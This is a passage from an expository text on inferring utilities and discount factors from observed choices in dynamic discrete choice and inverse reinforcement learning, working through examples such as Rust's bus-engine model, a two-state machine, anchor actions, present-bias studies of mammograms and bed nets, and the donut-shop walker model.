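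Rust also had the unusual advantage of being able to ask Zurcher directly. He showed Zurcher several curves for the monthly chance of replacing an engine at each mileage, and Zurcher picked those that level off at 7 or 8 percent beyond 350,000 miles. The myopic straight-line model instead predicts more than 20 percent at 450,000 miles. The records provide little evidence on which is right, because few buses ran beyond 300,000 miles on one engine.

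### A machine with two states

A smaller example shows why the fit is identical. A machine is either new or worn. If its owner replaces it, they get utility 0 this period and have a new machine in the next. If they keep it, new or worn, they have a worn machine in the next period. The owner chooses by softmax over soft Q with α = 1, and an observer has watched long enough to know the policy exactly. The owner replaces a new machine 10 percent of the time and a worn one 50 percent of the time. The observer wants to infer how much the owner values a period with each kind of machine.

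Replacing has the same consequences from either state, so Q(replace) has the same value, q, in both. Under softmax with α = 1, the soft value of a state equals q minus the log probability of replacing there, which is q + 2.303 for a new machine and q + 0.693 for a worn one. A new machine is therefore worth 1.609 more than a worn one, whatever γ is.

An owner who keeps the machine gives up this advantage next period, which costs 1.609γ today. The log odds of keeping are log 9, or 2.197, when the machine is new, and 0 when it is worn. So:

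U(keep, new) − 1.609γ = 2.197

U(keep, worn) − 1.609γ = 0

For every γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and each solution reproduces the policy perfectly.

| γ | Utility of keeping a new machine | Utility of keeping a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.197 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.002 | 0.805 |
| 0.9 | 3.646 | 1.448 |

The owner with γ = 0 doesn't care about next period and finds using a worn machine no better than replacing it, so they are indifferent and replace it half the time. The owner with γ = 0.9 would much rather use the worn machine today, but also replaces it half the time because the benefit of having a new machine tomorrow just balances today's loss.

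Both owners value a period with a new machine 2.197 more than a period with a worn one. They differ only in how unpleasant or expensive they find replacement, which is also where Rust had trouble with γ and R.

### Why the problem is general

Assuming that replacing was worth 0, whether the machine was new or worn, removed part of the ambiguity in this example. With n states and m actions, a utility function consists of n × m numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy has only n × (m − 1) free numbers. Without such assumptions, n utilities are therefore undetermined, one for each state, even if γ and α are known.

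Zurcher's problem has 90 mileage bands and two actions, so there are 180 utilities to infer from only 90 choice probabilities. Rust assumes that R is the same at every mileage and that c(0) is zero, which leaves 90 unknown costs (R and 89 running costs). The 90 probabilities are just enough to determine these costs, so they cannot also determine γ.

The shortage arises because the log odds in a state depend only on differences between Q-values there. It has a striking consequence: there is a utility function that fits any policy at all, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. Set the utility of each action to the logarithm of its probability:

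U(s, a) = (1/α) × log π(a|s)

For the machine, this makes replacing worth −2.303 when it is new and −0.693 when it is worn, while keeping is worth −0.105 when it is new and −0.693 when it is worn. To check this, suppose every state has a soft value of zero. The future then adds nothing to Q, so Q equals U, and the soft value of each state is (1/α) times the logarithm of the sum of its choice probabilities. Those probabilities sum to 1, so the soft value is zero, as supposed. Because every state is worth the same, an agent with this utility function has no reason to look ahead and behaves the same way whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

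All the other solutions come from adding one more term. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the full set for problems that end at a fixed time. Without an end date, and with α written out, the formula is:

U(s, a) = (1/α) × log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γ × Σ T(s′|s, a) × Φ(s′)

Here Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and it is the state's soft value. Adding the last two terms to a utility function is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent helpful intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best.

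Shaping works like a loan. Suppose the agent starts in state s0 and then passes through s1 and s2. In the first period, shaping adds Φ(s0) − γΦ(s1). In the second it adds Φ(s1) − γΦ(s2), which has a weight of γ when seen from the start. The γΦ(s1) terms cancel, and so does every later pair. All that remains is Φ(s0), which the agent receives whatever it does, so shaping gives it no reason to change its behaviour. (This cancellation depends on exponential discounting.)

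In one example, γ is 0.9, a worn machine has a potential of 1, and a new one has a potential of 0. Utility then rises by 1 for replacing a worn machine and by 0.1 for keeping one. It falls by 0.9 for keeping a new machine and stays at 0 for replacing one. The owner still replaces 10 percent of new machines and 50 percent of worn ones.

John Rust proved in 1994 that models of this kind are in general not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then worked out exactly how much the observed policy leaves undetermined. For any discount factor, any distribution of the hidden extras, and any current and future utilities for one reference action, exactly one utility function for the remaining actions fits the observed policy. They also cite Charles Manski's earlier observation that for every forward-looking model, there is a myopic model that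 predicts the same behaviour. In the two-state example, the myopic model is the owner with γ = 0.

### Anchor actions

An anchor action is one whose utility researchers fix in every state to get a unique answer. In the two-state example, it is replacing, with utility 0. Once γ and α are also fixed, the anchor determines all the other utilities. Researchers may instead assume that some cost is the same in all states, or that utility has a certain shape. But Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that any assumptions that fix the utilities uniquely are equivalent to choosing the values of an anchor. For utilities that can vary over time, Shehab and colleagues instead look for the utility function that fits the policy and changes the fewest times.

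A wrong anchor fits the choices as well as the right one, because the inferred utilities of the other actions adjust to compensate. Suppose γ is known to be 0.9 and the observer assumes that replacing is worth 0 in both states. In fact, the owner sells the old machine when replacing it, which adds 3 units of utility if the machine is new and nothing if it is worn. The true utilities of keeping are then 9.35 for a new machine and 4.15 for a worn one, but the observer infers 3.65 and 1.45. Both sets of utilities predict that the owner replaces a new machine exactly 10 percent of the time and a worn one exactly 50 percent of the time.

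The manufacturer then introduces a sturdier machine. If the owner keeps a new one, it has an even chance of still being new in the next period. The observer predicts that the owner will replace 64 percent of worn machines. The owner replaces 83 percent, because a machine that stays new for longer also keeps its resale value for longer, and the observer doesn't know about resale. An observer who had assumed γ = 0 would be even further off, predicting that the rate would stay at 50 percent. Before the sturdier machine arrived, the true model and both observers' models matched the owner's replacement rates exactly.

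Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a more detailed example with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it starts, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and recovers a scrap value when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low, and the researcher knows the firm's operating profit at each level, its discount factor (0.95) and its exact policy. This is not enough to infer the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value, so researchers usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The chances in the table are for a firm that is outside the market when demand is medium.

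| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entering now | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Chance after a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Chance after a 10% cut in the entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |

Setting the fixed cost to zero makes being active look very profitable, so only a huge entry cost can explain why firms ever stay out, and only a huge scrap value can explain why they ever leave. A 10 percent cut in that entry cost is worth 11.35 instead of 0.9, so the model predicts that firms will rush in and out of the market to collect the difference. Setting the scrap value to zero has the opposite effect. Entering must look attractive even though the firm will get nothing when it leaves, so the inferred entry cost is negative, as if someone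 paid firms to enter. A subsidy that cuts this cost by 10 percent shrinks that payment, so the model predicts less entry.

Similar assumptions matter with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. The model assumed that leaving a field out of crops involves no cost or benefit beyond the measured returns. They dropped this assumption and used farmland sale prices to measure what a field was worth to its owner, and the new estimates contradicted the assumption. Both versions of the model predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite changes after a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. This check assumes that the price of a field equals its value to the owner.

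### Predictions that survive

All three columns of the table agree about the flat subsidy because, for a given γ and α, choices determine the difference in value between always taking one action and always taking another. In the example with the resale price, starting from a new machine, always keeping it is worth 46.7 and replacing it every period is worth 30. For the observer who ignores resale, the values are 16.7 and 0. The difference is 16.7 in both cases. A subsidy of a known size changes this difference by a known amount, so the observer can predict the new behaviour without knowing the utilities.

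A percentage cut is different because its size depends on the level of a cost that choices don't reveal. If an observer has set the replacement cost to zero, a half-price offer will seem worthless. Rust's forecast has the same problem if higher mechanics' wages make engine replacement, say, 10 percent more expensive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the forecast then depends on the anchor.

Their general results assume that γ and the noise are known. These predictions are the same for every anchor:

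- the response to adding a known amount to any utility, and the resulting gain or loss to the agent;
- behaviour after an option disappears, if the consequences of the other options stay the same.

These usually depend on the anchor:

- the response to a percentage change in the utility of only some actions;
- behaviour if one group had another group's costs for some actions;
- behaviour after a change in how actions lead to future states, as with the sturdier machine.

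There are exceptions when the researcher knows more. In the entry example, a change in how demand fluctuates alters future states, but all three versions still predict the same effects, because the researcher knows the profit at each level of demand and the firm can't influence demand. A prediction that depends on the anchor can also still be useful. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, computes the range of outcomes consistent with the observed choices and a few mild assumptions, and shows that the range narrows as the researcher adds assumptions.

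If γ is also unknown, we can't be certain how an owner will respond even to a known subsidy or tax. Suppose the government introduces a permanent tax worth 1 unit of utility on each replacement of the two-state machine. The myopic owner's rate of replacing worn machines falls from 50 to 27 percent. The rate for the owner with γ = 0.9 falls only to 32 percent, because the tax also makes it more valuable to have a machine that won't need replacing soon. Rust found the same pattern when he used his straight-line models to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at different prices. The patient and myopic models agreed at the actual price of $4,343 for parts, but the myopic one predicted far more purchases at low prices and fewer at high ones. Because engine prices had hardly varied, Rust could not tell from Zurcher's purchases which model was right.

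The effect of a surprise one-period rebate is easier to predict. The rebate changes only today's utility, so a rebate worth 1 raises the replacement rate for worn machines to 73 percent whatever γ is, and an observer can't infer anything about γ from the response. The observer can learn about γ from the response to the permanent tax, provided the observer knows what the tax is worth to the owner and the owner expects it to last. The anchor doesn't have to be correct, because for each γ every anchor gives the same prediction. Distinguishing 27 percent from 32 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 400 decisions about worn machines.

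## Mammograms and bed nets: estimating discounting from field data

A permanent tax of known size can reveal how much a machine's owner discounts, but observers rarely get to impose one. They can sometimes use an exclusion restriction instead, which is an assumption that two situations give the agent the same immediate utility but lead to different futures. If the agent acts differently in the two situations, it must be because the futures differ, and the size of the difference in behavior shows how much the agent values the future.

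The example of the machine that is either new or worn needs only one extra situation. Suppose the owner, who replaces 10 percent of new machines and 50 percent of worn ones, gets an unexpected, one-off offer. If they keep their worn machine today, a mechanic will overhaul it overnight for free, and it will be as good as new tomorrow. The observer assumes that running this machine today is worth the same as running any other worn machine.

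With the offer, the owner has a new machine tomorrow whether they keep or replace, so only today's utility matters. If they keep the machine 81 percent of the time, the log odds are 1.450, and this is the utility of running a worn machine for a day. Without the offer, the log odds of keeping a worn machine are 0, so the prospect of having a worn machine tomorrow instead of a new one must cost exactly 1.450 today. The replacement rates have already shown that a new machine is worth 1.609 more than a worn one. The discount factor is therefore:

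γ = 1.450/1.609 = 0.90

The noise parameter α cancels out of the ratio of the two numbers. If α were 2 instead of 1, both numbers would be twice the true utilities.

The estimate of γ depends on the observer's assumptions. If the owner has to get up early to let the mechanic in, which lowers their utility by 0.3 units, they keep the machine 76 percent of the time, and an observer who ignores this inconvenience infers a γ of 0.71. The figure of 1.609 also assumes that replacement is worth the same for new and worn machines. An owner who gets 3 extra units for selling a new machine values it 4.609 more than a worn one and, with γ = 0.9, accepts the overhaul 98 percent of the time. An observer who ignores resale then calculates a γ of 2.58, which is impossible, so they know that something is wrong. With a resale bonus of only 0.1, they calculate 0.96, which is plausible, so they don't notice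 the error.

### When one comparison gives two answers

Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, work out what such comparisons reveal in general. (The article appeared in a journal in 2020.) Suppose an action gives the same utility in states s1 and s2. Let L(s) be the log odds of choosing it over the anchor action, whose utility is zero in every state. Then, with α = 1:

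L(s1) − L(s2) = γ × Σ D(s′) × V(s′)

Here D(s′) measures how differently the action affects the chance of reaching state s′ from the two starting points. It is the increase in that chance, relative to the anchor action, from s1 minus the same increase from s2. V(s′) is the soft value of s′, which the observer can calculate from the choice probabilities:

V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ × Σ T(s′|s, anchor) × V(s′)

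The utilities have dropped out, and γ is the only unknown. But γ also appears inside V, so the equation can have more than one solution. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which the two log odds differ by 0.04, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The future difference is worth 0.118 when γ = 0.34 and 0.042 when γ = 0.95, so multiplying it by γ gives about 0.04 in both cases.

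Many applied economists had assumed that a single exclusion restriction was enough, so this result should have surprised them more than it did. Abbring and Daljord prove that, unless the future differences are all zero, only finitely many discount factors can fit once values very close to 1 are ruled out on other grounds. Only one fits in replacement problems, because replacing resets the machine and the differences between the values of its states don't depend on γ. Only one fits, too, if the right-hand side always rises with γ. They show this for a model of women who gain experience by working and lose it by staying at home.

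Some real situations come close to the free overhaul. At one time, patients in the American Medicare drug programme paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same today, and helps them as much, whether they have spent $1,000 or $2,400 so far, but at $2,400 they will soon face higher prices. If patients cut back before they reach the threshold, they are looking ahead. Drivers who collect reward points on petrol offer a similar test, because the next tank costs the same and is equally useful however many points they have.

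The restriction is harder to justify for Zurcher's buses. Mileage is the only variable Rust observed that changed from month to month, so the restriction would require two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run. Abbring and Daljord call that questionable. Some agents' choices contain no information about discounting. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free has no reason to think ahead, so it behaves the same way at every γ.

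### Present bias adds another unknown

So far the owner has discounted exponentially. Suppose instead that they may have a present-bias factor β below 1 and that they foresee their own future bias. They accept the overnight overhaul 70 percent of the time. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will calculate γ = 0.847/1.609 = 0.53, but many combinations of β and γ fit equally well. The table lists three, with the same utilities in every row. The last column gives the owner's response to another surprise offer, where the mechanic comes tomorrow night if the owner keeps the machine both today and tomorrow.

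| β | γ | β × γ | Keeps it if the overhaul is tonight | Keeps it if the overhaul is tomorrow night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 70% | 57% |
| 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 70% | 61% |

The offer for tonight determines the product of β and γ fairly well but barely constrains either factor alone. The offer for tomorrow night separates them in principle, but it would take about 600 decisions to distinguish the owner without present bias from the one with β = 0.63, and several thousand to distinguish the two biased owners from each other. Naivety is even harder to detect. A naive owner with nearly the same β and γ makes the same choices without the offers, accepts tonight's overhaul just as often, and accepts tomorrow's at a rate within half a percentage point of the one in the table.

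Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, reach the same conclusion for sophisticated agents in general. They prove that two exclusion restrictions normally leave a finite number of (β, γ) pairs, and they show why at least three periods are necessary. In the last period there is no future to discount. In the period before it, the agent weighs the future by β × γ, so data from that period cannot separate the two factors. Separating them requires an earlier choice, in which the agent discounts the step from now to the next period by β × γ and each later step by γ alone.

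In their simulations of a three-period model, where two restrictions are known to give a unique answer, they can estimate the product precisely but not the separate factors. They report the same problem with margarine purchases, although the posted version omits the figures because the household data are proprietary. For margarine, the restriction is that a rival brand's price doesn't affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today. The rival's price still matters for the future, because households tend to become loyal to the brand they bought last and prices persist from week to week.

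An earlier analysis of the same purchases, which assumed exponential discounting, estimated a weekly γ of 0.41. At that rate, utility four weeks away has 3 percent of its full weight. People don't discount that steeply when they plan a pension, so the estimate probably reflects how little thought they give to margarine more than how patient they are. In these models, γ includes the effects of inattention as well as discounting.

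### The mammogram study

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, tried to estimate present bias and naivety together from women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Many women have mammograms less often than doctors recommend. They may dislike the examination, care little about their health in ten years' time, or keep putting it off because they believe they will go next time.

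The data come from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. In the model, a mammogram is unpleasant or expensive today but improves a woman's chances of staying alive and healthy. The excluded variables are characteristics that help predict her future health or survival but, by assumption, don't change how unpleasant or expensive the mammogram is today. Her mother's longevity is one example. A woman whose mother lived to an old age can expect to live longer herself, so she has more to gain from screening.

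The assumption is plausible but could be wrong. A woman whose mother died young may find the examination more frightening, or a clear result more comforting, and either would change the examination's immediate utility.

The model has three discounting parameters: γ, the woman's actual present-bias factor β, and the β she expects to have in the future. A fully naive woman expects her future β to be 1, and a partially naive one expects it to be between its true value and 1. Fang and Wang found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

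They also offered a proof that exclusion restrictions like theirs identify all the parameters for "almost all" data sets the model can generate. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this proposition, though not false, is void because it does not apply to any data the model could produce.

For example, suppose a model has one unknown, a, and predicts that two measurements will both equal a. The model can then produce only pairs of equal numbers. These make up a zero share of all possible pairs, so a theorem can hold for almost all pairs and still fail for every pair the model can produce. Fang and Wang's model also has more equations than unknowns, and the data sets it can produce make up a zero share of all conceivable data sets. The theorem they relied on allows exceptions of that size, so it may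 fail for every data set their model can produce.

In the example with one unknown, the data determine a. But a model with two unknowns can have more equations than unknowns and still leave the data unable to determine either one separately. This happens, for example, if the model predicts that three measurements will all equal the sum of the unknowns. Abbring and Daljord point out that Fang and Wang's argument applies equally to both models, so it can't show which kind theirs is. The model with the sum closely resembles the mammogram case, since β and γ affect choices mainly through their product.

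The estimates could still be correct. The comment leaves open whether partial naivety is identified, and in later work Abbring and colleagues say that Fang and Wang's model may be identified after all. They are more confident about a similar study of welfare recipients by Marc Chan. But without a proof, a reader can't tell whether the reported combination of β, expected β and γ is the only one that fits the mammogram records. Even a valid proof would show only that unlimited data give a unique answer. The results for sophisticated agents suggest that a realistic sample would determine the product of β and γ much better than their separate values, and the mammogram model also has a third parameter to estimate. The study is therefore better evidence that women give low weight to the benefits of screening than that naivety is the reason.

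### Bed nets sold with a commitment

Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for evidence closer to the preference reversals that define present bias, such as people's willingness to restrict their own future choices. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (2020), by Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi, uses data of this kind from rural Odisha, in eastern India. Insecticide-treated bed nets protect against malaria, but the insecticide wears off, so the nets need re-treatment. An intervention offered households nets on credit under two contracts. One covered only the net, and the household could pay cash for re-treatment later. The other included the later re-treatments in the loan.

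Sophisticated people who expect to balk at paying for re-treatment have a reason to choose the contract that includes it. Naive people expect to pay for it later, so they see no need to commit, and some of them then fail to re-treat the net. Contract choice and later behaviour together therefore give information about a household's type that a record of mammograms does not.

The researchers also used survey answers. Respondents chose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones at different dates, and a reversal in their choices suggests time inconsistency. They also estimated how likely malaria was with and without a net. Most field studies, including Fang and Wang's, have to assume that people know the true risks. Stated beliefs reduce the danger of mistaking someone who doubts that nets work for someone who doesn't care about the future.

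Mahajan and colleagues estimated that more than half of the population was time-inconsistent, and that the sophisticated people among them were considerably more present-biased than the naive ones. They treated the survey answers as a noisy signal of type, so a time-consistent person could sometimes give an inconsistent answer. But they had to assume that the answers were related to contract choices only through the person's type and the other things they measured. A household short of cash could violate this assumption and be mistaken for a sophisticated, present-biased one. It might prefer money now in the survey because a bill is due this week, and prefer the larger loan because it spreads the cost of re-treatment over a year.

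### The same agent in different environments

An exclusion restriction compares two states within one environment. An observer can instead watch an agent with fixed tastes in two environments where the same actions have different consequences. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that if the environments differ enough, the two policies determine the whole utility function up to an added constant. Their agent chooses by softmax over soft Q, and the observer knows γ, α and the transition probabilities. Normally, an observer can't distinguish utility functions that differ only by potential shaping, but shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment will usually change it in the other. Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave an exact test for whether the environments differ enough, which an observer can run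 on the transition probabilities before collecting any behaviour.

The owner with the resale bonus of 3 shows how much this can add. The observer doesn't know about resale or, this time, γ. When the sturdier machine arrives, the owner's replacement rate falls from 10 to 2.9 percent for new machines and rises from 50 to 82.5 percent for worn ones.

The log odds of keeping a worn machine fall from 0 to −1.55. Running it today is worth the same in both cases, so the fall comes entirely from the greater advantage of having a new machine tomorrow. The replacement rates show how much this advantage has grown. The log of the ratio between the two rates is 1.61 for the ordinary machine and 3.33 for the sturdier one. Neither number includes the resale bonus, but the bonus is the same for both machines, so it cancels from the difference of 1.72. Dividing 1.55 by 1.72 gives γ = 0.90. The change in the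 owner's decisions about new machines then gives the resale bonus of 3, which could not be inferred from choices about the ordinary machine alone.

This calculation requires new assumptions. The sturdier machine must be exactly as pleasant and cheap to run as the ordinary one, and the owner must know how long it lasts and choose as consistently as before. The calculation also assumes exponential discounting and softmax choice, and it would not work for an observer who had no idea how the owner plans.

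### Different planning horizons

Cao and colleagues showed that two different discount factors can help identify a utility function just as two environments can, if the observer knows both discount factors. Observers seldom do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Jiayu Yao and colleagues (2024) studied the harder problem in which several experts share a utility function but each has an unknown discount factor. Their algorithms find a shared utility function and a discount factor for each expert that together reproduce the experts' policies. But more than one solution can fit, and not knowing the discount factors enlarges the set of possible utility functions.

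Two owners of the ordinary machine who have the same tastes illustrate the difficulty. The observer correctly assumes that replacing is worth 0. One owner has γ = 0.9 and replaces 10 percent of new machines and 50 percent of worn ones. The other has γ = 0.5 and replaces 6 and 37 percent. The observer can tell which owner is more patient, but discount factors of 0.6 and 0.23 fit the two policies as well as the true values do. The more patient owner's γ could be anything from 0.34 to just below 1. If the observer learned one owner's discount factor from another source, they could calculate the other's.

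A single agent's horizon can also change, for example as a contract runs out. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that data from three dates can be enough to find γ, even when the observer doesn't know what happens after the last one. In the paper's example, a firm decides whether to repair a machine that is in either good or worn condition. A repair makes the machine 20 percentage points less likely to be worn next period. Over the three dates, the firm's repair rate rises from 25 to 27 to 34 percent for good machines, and from 58 to 60 to 67 percent for worn ones.

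Subtracting the log odds of repairing a good machine at the second date from those at the first gives −0.106. Immediate utility is the same at both dates, so it cancels, and the difference equals γ times the effect of repair times the corresponding change in how much worse a worn machine is than a good one. The observer knows neither γ nor this last change, but can use a second comparison, with the third date, to write the change in terms of choice probabilities and γ. After substitution, the equation is −0.106 = γ × (−0.132), so γ is 0.80.

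The method assumes exponential discounting, constant utilities and transition probabilities, and a firm that knows those probabilities. It also requires the firm's behaviour to change over time. If the firm repaired at the same rate on every date, every discount factor would fit the data, as with Zurcher.

Liu and Lin's simulations, with four states, seven dates and a true γ of 0.8, show how much data this can take. In the simplest of their better-informed designs, the typical error was still 0.055 with a million simulated histories. When they left out the equations for the final dates, the error rose to 0.305, too large to distinguish a patient firm from a fairly impatient one.

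Estimating discounting for present-biased agents requires further restrictions. Liu and Lin describe a method by Tsubota (2026) that estimates both β and γ from changes in choices over time. To separate the two, Tsubota assumes that certain combinations of states and actions give equal utility, which is again an exclusion restriction.

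## A walker who passes the donut shop: inferring preferences and bias together

The mammogram and bed-net studies estimated present bias from the choices of many people. In 2016, Evans and colleagues asked what an observer could learn about one person's bias from a single walk to lunch. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had usually treated every departure from the best plan as random error. Evans and colleagues instead built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into the decision model, and inferred them together with the person's utilities.

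The walker can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut chain. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the street map square by square, so we can count the steps.

| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| To the nearest donut shop, Donut South | 4 |
| To the other donut shop, Donut North | 5 |
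| To the café by the shortest route, past the door of Donut North | 7 |
| To the café by a detour, past the noodle shop | 9 |

Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but stops at Donut North. Beth takes the detour and eats at the café. Neither path makes sense for someone who plans consistently and chooses without error. If Alice wanted a donut, the other donut shop was closer, and if she wanted the café, she stopped three steps before reaching it. Beth walked two steps further than she had to.

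Hyperbolic discounting can explain both. Suppose k = 2 per step, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 22. At the start, the discounted value is 22/15, or 1.47, for the café and 10/9, or 1.11, for the nearest donut, so Alice heads for the café. Outside Donut North, a donut is one step away and the café is three steps away, so their discounted values are 10/3, or 3.33, and 22/7, or 3.14. Alice now prefers the donut, a change she didn't predict because she is naive.

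Beth has the same tastes and the same k, but she is sophisticated. She knows that the short route will end at Donut North, and when she sets out, a donut there is worth only 10/11, or 0.91. The detour is worth 22/19, or 1.16, slightly more than the nearest donut.

Both paths require the café's utility to lie in a fairly narrow range. The table shows where each type goes if k = 2, a donut is worth 10 and the walker makes no random errors.

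| Utility of the café | Naive walker | Sophisticated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16.7 | Nearest donut shop | Nearest donut shop |
| 16.7 to 21.4 | Sets off for the café, stops at Donut North | Nearest donut shop |
| 21.4 to 23.3 | Sets off for the café, stops at Donut North | Café by the detour |
| Above 23.3 | Café by the shortest route | Café by the shortest route |

If each meal had a single utility, no walker with a k of 1 or less would take the detour. Evans and colleagues allow for more kinds of temptation by giving each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

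### The term that separates the two types

Both types plan with the same two equations. They contain a delay d, which is the number of steps between now and the action that the walker is imagining:

π(a|s, d) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

The average is over the possible next states s′ and over the next action a′ that the walker expects to take. The types differ only in where a′ comes from:

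- a naive walker draws a′ from π(a′|s′, d + 1);
- a sophisticated walker draws a′ from π(a′|s′, 0).

The corner outside Donut North is four steps from the start. Alice imagines her choice there with d = 4, compares 10/11 with 22/15, and expects to walk on. Beth imagines it with d = 0, compares 10/3 with 22/7, and expects to stop. Both will choose with d = 0 when they reach the corner, so only Beth, the sophisticated walker, predicts her own behaviour correctly.

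The walker may also be wrong about which shops are open. In that case she assigns a probability to each possibility, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule when she sees a shop, and uses those probabilities to average Q.

### What a single path reveals

The observer applies Bayes' rule to the walker's utilities, beliefs, k, α and type together, with flat, independent priors. Evans and colleagues replaced the range of each continuous unknown with a grid of values, calculated the probability of the path for every combination, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This method is exact for the chosen grid, but it only works for small problems. Ten values for each of eight unknowns would give 100 million combinations, and the computer would have to solve the walker's planning problem for each one.

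Under the model, Alice's path implies that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, or she would not have set off towards it. But the difference must be too small for her to have resisted the donut.

Beth would take this path only if the café's utility fell within a range that depends on k. In the example with donuts worth 10, the café must be worth between 21.4 and 23.3 if k = 2, and between 22.3 and 26 if k = 4. If it were worth less, Beth would have gone straight for a donut, and if it were worth more, she could have walked past Donut North without stopping.

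Beth's path has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed and she may not have known. She could have been heading there, found it shut and carried on to the café. The path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but it gives no evidence of how much she likes them if she thought it was closed. To infer the utility of noodles, the observer also has to infer what she believed.

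### Donuts twice, the café once

In another example, the observer sees the same person on three occasions. She goes to the café once, by Beth's detour, and eats donuts twice, on maps altered by changes such as a closed road and an extra donut shop. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she chose donuts more often.

The detour is the deciding evidence that the walker likes the café but is easily tempted by donuts. A consistent donut lover would not go to the café at all, and a consistent café lover would take the shorter route. A sophisticated walker who likes the café but is easily tempted would take the detour, and would sometimes end up with a donut where she can't avoid passing a shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise, which also makes its predictions of her future choices vague.

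Still, 0.59 is not much better than even odds. Evans and colleagues report that this probability rises when the prior for α makes high noise less likely.

Alice's path shows why this prior matters so much. In one example in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, meals are worth between 1 and 3 and each step subtracts 0.1. A consistent donut lover who goes to Donut North instead of Donut South walks one extra step, so she loses only 0.1. In a straight choice between the two shops, she would go north 27 percent of the time if α = 10, but only about once in 22,000 trips if α = 100.

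Suppose an observer initially thinks that a consistent donut lover is nine times as likely as a naive café lover. After seeing Alice's path, an observer who is sure that α = 10 still thinks the donut lover is at least twice as likely, while one who is sure that α = 100 thinks the naive café lover is more than 2,000 times as likely. The same trade-off between noise and discounting arises in the choice between 10 now and 20 later, but here it also affects which food the observer infers that Alice prefers.

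### What human judges made of the same paths

Alice and Beth are fictional, so there are no true tastes to check the model against. Evans and colleagues instead compared it with people's judgements, reasoning that people have plenty of practice working out what others want in everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own, so the researchers did not introduce the idea of temptation. But the earlier walks made a simple liking for donuts less plausible.

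The second experiment left out the earlier walks and did not say whether the walker knew which shops were open. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, or liking the other branch better. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation fits the paths only for a narrow range of utilities. The agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, since the researchers sorted the answers into only four categories, including "other".

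In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two donut meals and one café meal, and 27 of them (54 percent) inferred a preference for the café. The paper compares this with the model's 59 percent and reports a 95 percent margin of error of 7 points. For 50 people, 7 points is only the standard error, and the 95 percent margin is about 14. Even with the smaller margin, the result is consistent with guessing.

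The two percentages also measure different things. If all 50 people had thought the café 59 percent likely to be her favourite and had named the more likely option, all 50 would have named the café. An even split could mean that each person was unsure, or that half were confident in one answer and half in the other.

The experiments show that people readily explain such paths by temptation and false beliefs rather than just counting choices, but they can't show that these explanations are correct. If people are too quick to see weakness of will in others, a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. One option would be to follow real people whose preferences the researchers had measured in some other way.

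### A detour without hyperbolic discounting

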